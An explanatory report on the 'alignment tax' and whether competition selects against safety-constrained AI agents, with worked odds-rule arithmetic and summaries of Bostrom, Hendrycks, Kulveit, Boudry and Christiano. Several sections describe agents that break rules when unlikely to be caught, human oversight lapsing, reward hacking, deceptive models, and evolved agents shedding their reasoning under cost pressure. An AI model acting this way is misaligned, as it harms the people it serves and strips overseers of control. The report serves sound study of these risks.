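# The alignment tax as a selection pressure against safety-constrained AI agents

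## What the alignment tax is and how a cost becomes selection

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the extra money, time or computing an AI system needs, or the performance it loses, because it keeps to safety constraints, compared with an equally capable system that does not. This report concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software or handling customer complaints, with little supervision. Developers train most of these agents to refuse certain requests. They also filter the agents' inputs and outputs, and have people or other programs check the work. An agent that gives up some actions, speed or output because of such measures is called constrained, and an otherwise similar agent without those limits is called unconstrained.

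If safety limits make agents more expensive or less capable, and if cheaper or more capable agents spread faster, constrained agents could lose ground to unconstrained ones even if nobody wants AI to become less safe. Biologists measure this kind of disadvantage with the selection coefficient. Researchers disagree about whether the alignment tax behaves like one, and much of the disagreement comes from equating a cost with a selection coefficient.

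### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, first put the idea as a claim about time, in an essay that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to 22 February 2017. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and computing power, one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of success, and another that cuts every corner. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He argued mainly from other branches of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and a space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more checking beforehand. These are analogies rather than measurements, and he had in mind a superintelligence, which would be much more powerful than the agents now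 on sale.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought the word "tax" to a wider audience in an August 2019 talk in San Francisco, where he credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry quotes him defining the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". By alignment, as distinct from competence, he meant that an AI is robustly trying to do what its operator wants. The published version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), also discusses ways to reduce the tax.

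Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying, according to the EA Forum entry, means persuading individual developers to bear the tax or arranging for a group of them to bear it together. Reducing means favouring algorithms that are already easy to align, or finding ways to align the others with less effort. Commenting on the overview slide in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that much policy work amounts to improving the ability to pay. The distinction matters when developers compete, because a technique that halves the tax also halves the competitive disadvantage for everyone who adopts it. A developer who only agrees to pay is still at the full disadvantage against rivals who may not be paying, and has to agree again with each new model.

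The entry on the term at LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the only options are an unaligned system or none. According to the entry, the real tax is likely to fall somewhere in between. The entry leaves out the possibility that the tax might be negative, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic took seriously early on.

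Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raise that possibility in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They measured the tax by comparing the test scores of language models of various sizes with and without a long opening prompt, which contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores, while the two largest models did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, a test in which a model completes a passage, scores fell slightly for models of every size, though trivial changes in the formatting of the questions affected scores much more. A prompt is about the gentlest alignment method, and the paper warns that more intensive methods may carry a larger tax.

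The technical definition in current use follows directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a subtraction:

tax = (score before safety training) − (score after safety training)

where both scores come from the same set of general tests. A model that falls from 70 points to 67 has paid a tax of 3. One cause, on their account, is interference: safety training adjusts some of the same internal parameters that support the model's general skills. They add that badly calibrated refusals and the choice of training data can contribute as well. The subtraction is handy for comparing training methods. As a measure of commercial disadvantage it is too narrow, since test scores do not register a slower product, a larger wage bill or a customer who left after a refusal.

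### What the tax consists of

Developers bear some of the alignment tax before they sell anything. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, counts researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers as development taxes. He roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, these taxes came to 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. He treats elapsed time as a separate tax. Turning GPT-3 into a usable assistant took about nine months, but by the time he was writing, his team could do the same work in about three by reusing code and data. Most of the development expense does not grow with the size of the model, so a developer with many customers can spread it across them.

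Lost capability is different, because buyers notice it. Leike suggests translating it into computing: how much more must the aligned model spend, while answering, to get back to the score of the unaligned one? If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. Suppose instead that it needs four attempts on one task in ten and a single attempt on the rest. Total computing is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which overlooks that the hard tasks would have taken one attempt anyway.)

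Safeguards also add running costs, even when they don't make the model less capable. A filter that reads every message needs computing, as does a second model that watches the first. A safety prompt takes up some of the limited text a model can consider at once and uses computing each time, which is why Askell and colleagues tried training its effect into the model instead. These costs recur with every task, so unlike development expense, they don't shrink per customer as the customer base grows.

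An agent can also lose business by refusing requests, since a competitor may accept them. Some refusals are deliberate, and others are over-refusals, in which the agent turns down a harmless request by mistake. Leike cites DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. He calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

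Finally, oversight takes time during the work. An hour-long job takes two hours if the agent must stop three times and wait twenty minutes each time for a person's approval. The delay doesn't matter for an overnight report, but for an agent that bids in auctions or answers callers, it may be a greater disadvantage than all the other items combined.

### How a cost turns into selection

A cost alone does not amount to selection, since an expensive product can stay on the market for decades. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses three conditions for selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three.

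Agents vary because one company keeps an approval step that another removes, and two companies that start from the same model may give it quite different rules. Agents inherit traits because developers adjust an existing model to make the next one, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. The unit that persists is therefore a lineage, meaning all the copies and successors that share one model family or training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training, deployment and replacement, usually some months to a year.

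Inheritance also crosses company boundaries, because firms copy what sells. In Hendrycks's example, Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so a rival's decision spread Chrome's design. Constraints can also spread or disappear without one company displacing another. A developer may remove a constraint from a line of agents that continues to thrive under the same brand, or add one that other developers copy. Measuring whether constrained agents survive therefore requires counting agents with and without the constraint, since the success or failure of particular companies can be a poor guide.

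The third condition, differential growth, does not require the agents to be ambitious, because people do the selecting. Three groups matter most. Buyers choose which agent to use and how widely, and they see prices, refusals and waiting times. Developers choose which model to build on and which safeguards to carry over, and they see staff costs and launch dates. Investors choose whose growth to finance, and they mostly see revenue and margins. A disadvantage that none of these people notices has no effect on which agents spread. Likewise, if a constraint spares strangers some harm but no one in the three groups gains from it, that benefit does nothing to offset the constraint's disadvantages.

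Developers may also give the alignment tax too much weight. The essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* points out that before a launch, developers are vividly aware that they could lose to a faster rival and that their precautions could prove unnecessary. The embarrassment that precautions would have prevented becomes vivid only afterwards.

### Fitness, the selection coefficient and the odds rule

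Hendrycks uses "fitness" for the degree to which an AI system propagates. To calculate with it, let fitness be the factor by which a type of agent's deployed use grows from one generation to the next. Suppose the use of unconstrained agents triples, a fitness of 3, while the use of constrained agents grows by a factor of 2.85. The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which the constrained type falls short:

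s = 1 − (constrained fitness ÷ unconstrained fitness) = 1 − 2.85 ÷ 3 = 0.05

Both types grow fast in this example, so the makers of constrained agents would report record sales even as those agents' share of all deployed agents fell. If constrained agents grew faster than unconstrained ones, s would be negative.

The share, x, is the fraction of deployed agents that are constrained. Its movement is easiest to follow through the odds, x ÷ (1 − x), which is simply the number of constrained agents for each unconstrained one. Call the numbers C and U. After one generation C has become C times the constrained fitness, and U has become U times the unconstrained fitness. Dividing one by the other gives

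new odds = old odds × (constrained fitness ÷ unconstrained fitness) = old odds × (1 − s)

so that after t generations with the same s,

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − s)^t

If constrained agents hold 90% of a market, the odds are 9 to 1. Their share falls to 50% when the odds reach 1 to 1, which happens when (1 − s)^t = 1/9, or t = ln 9 ÷ −ln(1 − s). This takes about 43 generations with s = 0.05 (2.197 ÷ 0.0513) and about 219 with s = 0.01. Falling from 50% to 10% takes just as long, because the odds must again fall by a factor of nine.

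| s | Generations from 90% to 50% | Years, at six months per generation | Years, at one year per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 109 | 219 |
| 0.05 | 43 | 21 | 43 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The length of a generation matters as much as the selection coefficient. A coefficient of 0.01 hardly warrants a policy if generations last a year, but it is quite alarming if AI systems someday redesign themselves every week, because 219 generations would then pass in a little over four years.

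The decline also starts slowly. With s = 0.05, the constrained share falls from 90% to 89.5% in the first generation and to about 84% after ten. When the share is near 50%, it falls by 1.3 percentage points per generation, almost three times the initial pace. With s = 0.01, the share falls by a tenth of a point in the first generation, which no survey of the AI market could distinguish from noise. A few years of steady market shares are therefore weak evidence that s is zero, though they rule out a large s.

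The value of s can change between generations, in which case the odds are multiplied by each generation's own (1 − s). If s is 0.05 for ten generations and a better training method then brings it to zero, the share stops falling at about 84% and stays there. It recovers only if s becomes negative for a while.

The coefficient compares agents that differ only in the constraint, but real products always differ in other ways too. A constrained lineage may be gaining share because it writes better code. Without the constraint, it might have gained even more, or less if buyers like the constraint, and it is impossible to tell which from sales figures alone.

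### Why a tax of 5% is not a selection coefficient of 0.05

The alignment tax is a gap between two products, while s is a gap between two growth rates. A steady gap between products often produces no lasting gap in growth, so we cannot treat a 5% tax as a value of s in the table above and conclude that constrained agents have 43 generations left before they lose their majority.

Suppose constrained agents would hold 90% of the market if everything else were equal, and the tax makes them 5% more expensive. Buyers make a new choice each generation. If they care little about price, so that each 1% of extra price lowers the odds of their choosing a constrained agent by about 1%, the odds drop from 9 to 8.57 and the share from 90% to 89.6%. If they are very sensitive to price, and each 1% lowers the odds by nearly 10%, the odds drop to about 5.5 and the share to 84.7%. In the next generation the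 buyers and the 5% price gap are the same, so the share stays at 84.7%. In terms of the odds rule, the price-sensitive market has a large s in the first generation, enough to match ten generations of s = 0.05, and an s of zero in every generation after that.

Leike warns that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, since being more expensive than rivals could lose many customers "in the long run". This could describe either a one-time loss or a continuing decline. Customers take time to leave because contracts expire at different dates and some people never compare prices, so a one-time loss may spread over several generations and look like steady decline. The difference shows only later, when the market share either levels off or keeps falling.

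The loss compounds only if each generation's share sets the base from which the next one grows. The most obvious way this happens is through reinvested revenue. Suppose a unit of computing that runs agents for one generation brings in $100 of sales and costs $60 to operate, and another unit costs $40 to buy. An unconstrained developer has $40 left per unit and buys one more, which doubles its fleet. A constrained developer loses 5% of its sales to refusals and delays, so it has $35 left and buys seven eighths of a unit, and its fleet grows by a factor of 1.875. Then s = 1 − 1.875 ÷ 2 = 0.0625, a little more than the tax. The shortfall repeats because the next generation's sales depend on this generation's fleet, and a constrained developer's share falls from 90% to 50% in 34 generations.

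The same 5% loss of sales produces very different coefficients when the financing changes:

| How developers pay for new computing | Unconstrained growth | Constrained growth | s | Generations from 90% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profits; old computing stays in use | 2.00 | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 34 |
| Own profits; all computing wears out each generation | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 16 |
| Own profits plus $160 of outside money per existing unit | 6.00 | 5.875 | 0.021 | 104 |
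| Own profits plus $4 of outside money per dollar of profit | 6.00 | 5.375 | 0.104 | 20 |

In both of the last two rows, the unconstrained developer receives $160 for each unit. Investors reduce the effect of the tax to almost nothing if they hand out money in proportion to existing size, but multiply it fivefold if they hand it out in proportion to profit. The figures are invented, and they assume that developers can sell whatever they have the computing to run. That assumption will not hold in a saturated market, where the calculation goes back to the one-time case. Still, a 5% tax can mean an s of 0.02 or 0.125, depending on facts unrelated to safety.

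Delay follows the same pattern. Suppose use of each lineage doubles with every new model, and new models come every twelve months. If a constrained developer falls a month behind once and then keeps pace, the odds fall by about 6% and stay there. If safety work adds a month to every cycle, the constrained lineage doubles only every thirteen months. It then grows by a factor of 1.896 over twelve months instead of 2, which is an s of 0.05 each year. If Yudkowsky's 50% applied to every cycle, the lineage would double every eighteen months, and s would be about 0.21. But his claim was about a single project, and the team that Leike described got faster with practice.

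Selection can also work through the product itself. Hendrycks notes that a supplier keeps improving a product that sells well and competitors imitate it, so an early lead can bring in the money and attention that produce the next one. Leike describes another mechanism, in which the tax itself grows. Suppose developers use AI systems to do the alignment research for each successor, and this work would take 1% of the successor's development budget without any tax. A 1,000% tax on the research systems would raise that to only 11%, which a developer could bear. But this holds only as long as each new generation's tax is not much higher than the last. Otherwise, the taxes accumulate across generations and soon become unaffordable.

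These examples all assume that s stays the same however common constrained agents are. Often s will change with their share of the market, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. If nearly every agent keeps its promises, businesses may stop checking, and the rare agent that cheats does very well. As cheats multiply, businesses start checking again and cheating becomes less rewarding, so the market may settle at a mixture of both types. Constraints can also become more advantageous as they spread. When most agents follow a common safety standard and decline to deal with those that don't, an unconstrained newcomer finds few partners. The odds rule still works for each generation if s is the value at the current share, but extending a single measured value decades ahead is no longer reliable. In a market with such a standard, constrained agents might take over completely if they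 start at 80% but disappear if they start at 20%.

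## The view that the cost drives constrained agents out

On the most pessimistic view, constrained agents are at a disadvantage whether they are common or rare, and nothing offsets the disadvantage long enough for them to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about minds in general in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), and later writers applied it to AI systems and the institutions that use them.

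### Bostrom on values that do not pay

Bostrom compares eudaemonic agents, which spend part of their resources on things that make life worth living, such as friendship, art and play, with fitness-maximisers, which spend everything on surviving and multiplying. Suppose both earn a 20% return on their resources in each generation, and the eudaemonic agents spend a quarter of their earnings on music while the fitness-maximisers reinvest everything. The eudaemonic agents' resources then grow by 15% per generation and the fitness-maximisers' by 20%, so s is 1 − 1.15 ÷ 1.20, or about 0.04. By the odds rule, the eudaemonic agents fall from 90% of all resources to 50% in about 52 generations, even though their own resources have grown more than a thousandfold.

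In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people who have copied their minds into computers find it cheaper to buy a mental skill from a specialist supplier than to keep it themselves. They hand over one function after another until the economy consists of complex, productive systems with no conscious beings in them. In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but endless repetitive work is the most competitive way to live, and humour, love and games disappear. Bostrom grants that evolution gave humans these pleasures, perhaps because a joke or a song shows off abilities that are hard to fake. But if future agents find more efficient ways to verify each other's abilities, joking will use resources without giving them a competitive benefit.

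An agent that sees this coming cannot prevent it alone, because spending resources on prevention slows its own growth. Even if most agents hold back, the rest multiply until they are the majority. Bostrom concludes that the only remedy under these conditions is to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits lead to growth. Taxes, subsidies or limits on copying could make the valued traits lead to growth again. These measures would have to apply everywhere, or growth would move to places without them. He therefore thinks the remedy requires a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A world government would qualify, and a moral code that almost everyone upholds and enforces might too.

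Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* presents the rise of farming as a possible precedent. Farmland fed more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome. Assadi adds that a community can escape this pressure without global coordination if defence is much easier than attack, because it can then ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

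Costly practices can also last a long time. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He suggests that modern societies are rich enough to afford such choices, and that technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. Both explanations fit AI companies that have plenty of investors and replace their models every few months. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also warns that selection can be slow, so Bostrom could be right about the long run, but his argument may not help much in predicting the next ten years.

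### Hendrycks on constraints as handicaps

Bostrom stipulates that music is useless in competition, while Hendrycks argues that safety constraints put the agents that have them at a disadvantage. He expects companies to give agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints, which are rules the agent must follow while pursuing the goal. A careful company's agent must never break the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught, or to take the risk when the fine is smaller than the profit. The unscrupulous agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and a few things more, so it should do at least as well.

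Suppose each agent handles 1,000 jobs that bring in $100 each, and on 20 of those jobs breaking a rule would bring in another $300. An agent that follows the rules earns $100,000 and one that breaks them earns $106,000, so the first earns 5.7% less. If one violation in ten leads to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine per violation is $300, which cancels the extra $300. The argument also depends on nobody being able to tell the agents apart in advance. If clients can, some will refuse to deal with an agent that might cheat them.

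Hendrycks expects human oversight to weaken too. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction they stop checking in order to save money. An off-switch can also put an agent at a disadvantage, because a company will more readily discard an agent that is easy to deactivate than one it has built into its daily operations. Governments and militaries face the same pressure, since a country that declines the most effective agents may lose to one that accepts them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that competition with other adaptive agents could make the selection stronger.

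Hendrycks cites the history of AI methods as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not anticipated. Developers accepted less transparency each time, but they got far more capable systems in return, so this history doesn't show that they would drop a safeguard for a 5% gain.

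### Kulveit and colleagues on the institutions that might intervene

Bostrom's solution is coordination, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will weaken the institutions that would have to coordinate. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies than people, so a company that insists on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. They also expect investors to favour businesses that grow by copying software over those that must train people. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI systems. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop learning to do it themselves, which presumably leaves fewer people able to check the machines.

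For now, the economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Governments also need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does more than voting or boycotts to keep institutions attentive to human interests. If AI does most of the work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like one funded by oil. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying for more of it, and rivalry between states discourages any one government from slowing down. All of this could happen even if every AI agent did exactly what its operator asked.

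These are predictions rather than measurements, and the most serious ones concern AI that can replace nearly all human labour. They also apply more to some constraints than to others. Requiring a person's approval slows every job, and the delay matters more as agents get faster, whereas refusing to help build weapons makes almost no difference on jobs where nobody asks for that help.

### The shared argument

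All three works rely on some version of the following argument, here put in terms of constrained agents:

1. Constrained agents do less, work more slowly or cost more than otherwise similar agents. (Empirical.)
2. The people who choose agents respond to this disadvantage, and the constraints bring them no benefit large enough to make up for it. (Empirical.)
3. The resulting shortfall in growth recurs in every generation and does not shrink towards zero. (Empirical.)
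4. No law, agreement or protected market cancels the shortfall for long. (Empirical, though it is a forecast about institutions and nobody can check it yet.)
5. If one type's growth falls short of another's by at least some fixed fraction in every generation, its share approaches zero. (Mathematical; it follows from the odds rule.)

Therefore, constrained agents will dwindle to a negligible share.

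The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but only if each one holds in full. For example, constrained agents could always grow more slowly without being driven out. If s began at 0.05 and halved in every generation, their market share would only ever fall from 90% to 89%.

Bostrom mostly assumes that constraints are a disadvantage and argues about coordination. Hendrycks argues that constraints are a disadvantage and that people will select against them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that institutions will step in. None of them estimates s for any real constraint.

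### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that it will therefore produce selfish AI. The conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Blind selection in the wild favours creatures that look after themselves, but dog breeders often kill aggressive animals or keep them from reproducing, so in many breeds meeker dogs have more descendants. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also expects people to decide, at least initially, which lineages receive computing power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that users' preferences are making AI submissive and flattering,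 with no desire to dominate anyone.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics predicted that competing suppliers would let standards slip.

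This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's prediction that AI will become selfish and power-hungry, but a much weaker one to the claim that constrained agents will lose ground, which does not require blind selection. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs, and a military could breed lethal AI in the same way. If the outcome depends on what AI developers want, those competing for customers may want fewer constraints.

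Foresight alone does not stop developers from dropping safeguards. Suppose ten developers each sell $100 million of agent services, and all have the same safeguard. A developer that drops it wins $2 million of business from every rival that still has it, but each dropped safeguard also costs each of the ten developers $1 million in lost public trust. Whatever the others do, a developer is $17 million better off without the safeguard, because it wins or avoids losing $18 million in sales and loses $1 million in trust. All ten therefore drop it, even though they could have predicted that none would gain customers and each would end up $10 million poorer than if they had all kept it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce outcomes that no participant intended, though they doubt that selfish AI would be one of them.

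Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures, and they face a trade-off between making the system useful and keeping it controllable. They had earlier objected that users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting, and that markets may reward an early launch over a safe one. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that dogs also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, who produced many kinds of dog. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception reduces a model's fitness. These are good reasons to doubt that a single dangerous type will take over everywhere, but they don't show that buyers will pay for a constraint whose benefits go to somebody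 else.

Breeders can also lose a trait without meaning to. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The researchers never told the agents the rules.

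Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, but fell to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. It fell because the token charge bankrupted the agents that wrote out their working. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and was bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used the final average of 160 could last until the seventeenth. One evolved prompt contained the instruction "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy did not fall in a comparison population from which the researchers removed agents at random, so the collapse was caused by selection and not by the rewording of prompts.

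Few real customers would keep paying full price for wrong sums. But they might well pay the same for an agent with or without a safeguard if the safeguard prevents a harm that is rare or falls on strangers. A market that rewards only speed and low cost could then remove the safeguard even though nobody objects to it.

The strength of the reply to Boudry and Friederich therefore depends on the constraint. Airline passengers want safe planes because they fly in them, and a breeder who caters to such customers will keep the constraints that protect them. Most people who buy electricity never visit the reactor, so regulation probably did more than customer demand to make nuclear power safe. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since a reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can do harm in many ways.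 The decline argument is strongest for constraints that buyers do not value and regulators cannot easily check.

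## The view that the cost is small, temporary or negative

The decline argument assumes that constraints put an agent at a lasting disadvantage. Some critics reply that alignment is part of what makes an AI system worth buying. Others argue that an agent with good aims can compete exactly as its rivals do and act on those aims later. Still others expect the tax to change as the technology matures, and eventually to fall. These replies rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

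### Alignment as part of the product

A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with ten more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers turn base models into assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed RLHF as an alignment technique, and customers liked the result. Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion.

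AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, generalises from this history in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). It argues that the best case is a negative tax, where alignment makes a system more capable, rather than a tax of zero. The leading developers all use RLHF, including some that AE Studio suspects of caring little about alignment, because they could not compete without it. AE Studio also credits training that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer, with making OpenAI's o1 models more capable and harder to trick into giving harmful answers. OpenAI's public documentation did not confirm that it had trained o1 this way.

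Whether RLHF has a negative tax depends on what it is compared with. Suppose customers would pay $40 a month for a base model, $100 for an assistant trained only to be helpful, and $97 for one trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The assistant that refuses is worth $57 more than the base model but $3 less than the helpful-only assistant. Its real competitor is the helpful-only assistant, so the tax that matters for selection is 3%. A commenter on AE Studio's essay made much the same objection, doubting that a model would become less capable if its raters rewarded helpfulness and ignored harmlessness.

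The commenter also described an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent check whether the action will work, whether it will hurt anyone, or both. The method is useful for both safety and capability, but adding the check for harm takes slightly longer, so the safety part still has a small positive tax. AE Studio replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability, and gave RLHF as the best example. But a developer can run RLHF with raters who reward only obedience, and get a capable assistant that will help with anything. For selection purposes, a technique has a negative tax only if rivals cannot get the extra capability without the extra safety.

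Honesty towards the user may make an agent more competitive. OpenAI reported in 2026 that mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning made it more truthful and more open to correction. The model also did better on tests of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A programming agent that does not fake its test results is worth more to the person paying for it, and a rival can hardly offer the same reliability without the honesty. But the rival can still train an agent to be honest with customers while letting it help them defraud others.

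AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025) lists ten further techniques that it says improve both safety and performance. Most of them make answers more accurate, for instance by training a second model to criticise the first or by giving feedback on each step of a mathematical solution. These techniques bring real improvements, but they do not require an agent to give up any profitable action. Another, averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, only limits how much capability the model loses, so the tax is still positive. AE Studio grants that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax.

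An alignment technique that improves performance can still put a developer behind. If $10 million of alignment research raises a model's score by two points, but the same money spent directly on capability would have raised it by five, the developer ends up three points behind a rival with the same starting score that spent the money on capability.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a geometric account of the trade-off. The internal state of a model can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and Young assumes that safety and capability correspond to directions in that space. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability directions. If the angle between them is θ, then

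tax rate = cos² θ

At 90 degrees the tax rate is zero, so a developer can improve safety without affecting capability. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and at 45 degrees it is 0.5. The rate is a square, so it can never be negative. This is compatible with the success of RLHF because Young's theory concerns the frontier, where a developer cannot gain more of one quality without losing some of the other. Base models were far from that frontier, so training could improve both at once.

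### Copying rivals and acting on good aims later

People who make a different defence accept that competition is ruthless but deny that good aims are a handicap. The defence is named after the strategy-stealing proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

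Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to AI. The assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI has for shaping the long-term future, people with aligned AI can follow an equivalent plan and gain as much influence for their resources. The influence must be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it. If this is right, an agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to make paperclips will behave almost identically until the competition is over.

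Bostrom's example of music-loving agents shows how much delaying spending can help. If the agents had reinvested everything during the 52 generations in which their share of all resources fell from 90% to half, they would have grown as fast as their rivals and kept their 90%. They would then have had about 13,000 times their original resources to spend on music, instead of about 1,400 times.

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, estimated how much good aims would slow a civilisation's expansion in an extreme case. Two civilisations spread through space with self-copying probes. One wants to fill its worlds with happy lives and the other only wants to spread. Every probe must carry an AI system, star maps and a technical library anyway, so an instruction to create happy societies later might add one part in a billion to the stored data. Most of a probe's mass is not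 data storage, so the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the faster probes had travelled 10 billion light-years, the slower ones would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

If that delay is treated as a selection coefficient of one in a trillion per stop, the happier civilisation would take about 2.2 trillion stops to fall from a 90% share to 50%. Probes that stop every five light-years make only 2 billion stops over the whole journey. Shulman noted that the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, so colonisation ends before such a small disadvantage can add up. Digital copies can also include error correction, which makes the instruction unlikely to mutate away. The figures are guesses, but they make it plausible that an aim puts an agent at very little disadvantage while the agent is not yet acting on it.

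Strategy-stealing has several exceptions. Christiano considers the difficulty of alignment the most obvious one. People cannot copy an unaligned AI's strategy without an AI that will reliably carry it out for them. People may also care less about the distant future than their competitors do and spend more of their resources now. Christiano thinks this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the competition afterwards. He also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

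Wei Dai, who writes often about alignment, objected that an AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, and that people may not understand an unaligned AI's best strategies well enough to copy them. Christiano answered that the AI should serve the preferences its user would have after reflection, including the wish to gain influence and keep control of it. This answer may work for an AI with broad authority to plan, but less well for one that needs a person's approval at every step.

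Philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds further exceptions in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). Humans are fragile, and protecting them uses resources that an AI that doesn't care about them can spend on growth. An agent that does not mind if its successors have different values also saves the resources needed to prevent that. The hardest rivals to compete with are those that value expansion for its own sake, which Carlsmith calls "locusts". They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and an agent that wants to use the galaxy for something else cannot copy them without destroying what it is competing for.

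Carlsmith also separates the difficulty of giving an AI good values from any disadvantage that comes from the values themselves, such as a rule against lying. The proof about noughts and crosses depends on both players having the same moves, so it fails if one player may never use the centre square. An agent that hopes to cure diseases can bid, advertise and reinvest like a ruthless competitor. But an agent that must never deceive customers cannot copy a rival that profits by deceiving them, or put off being honest until it has won.

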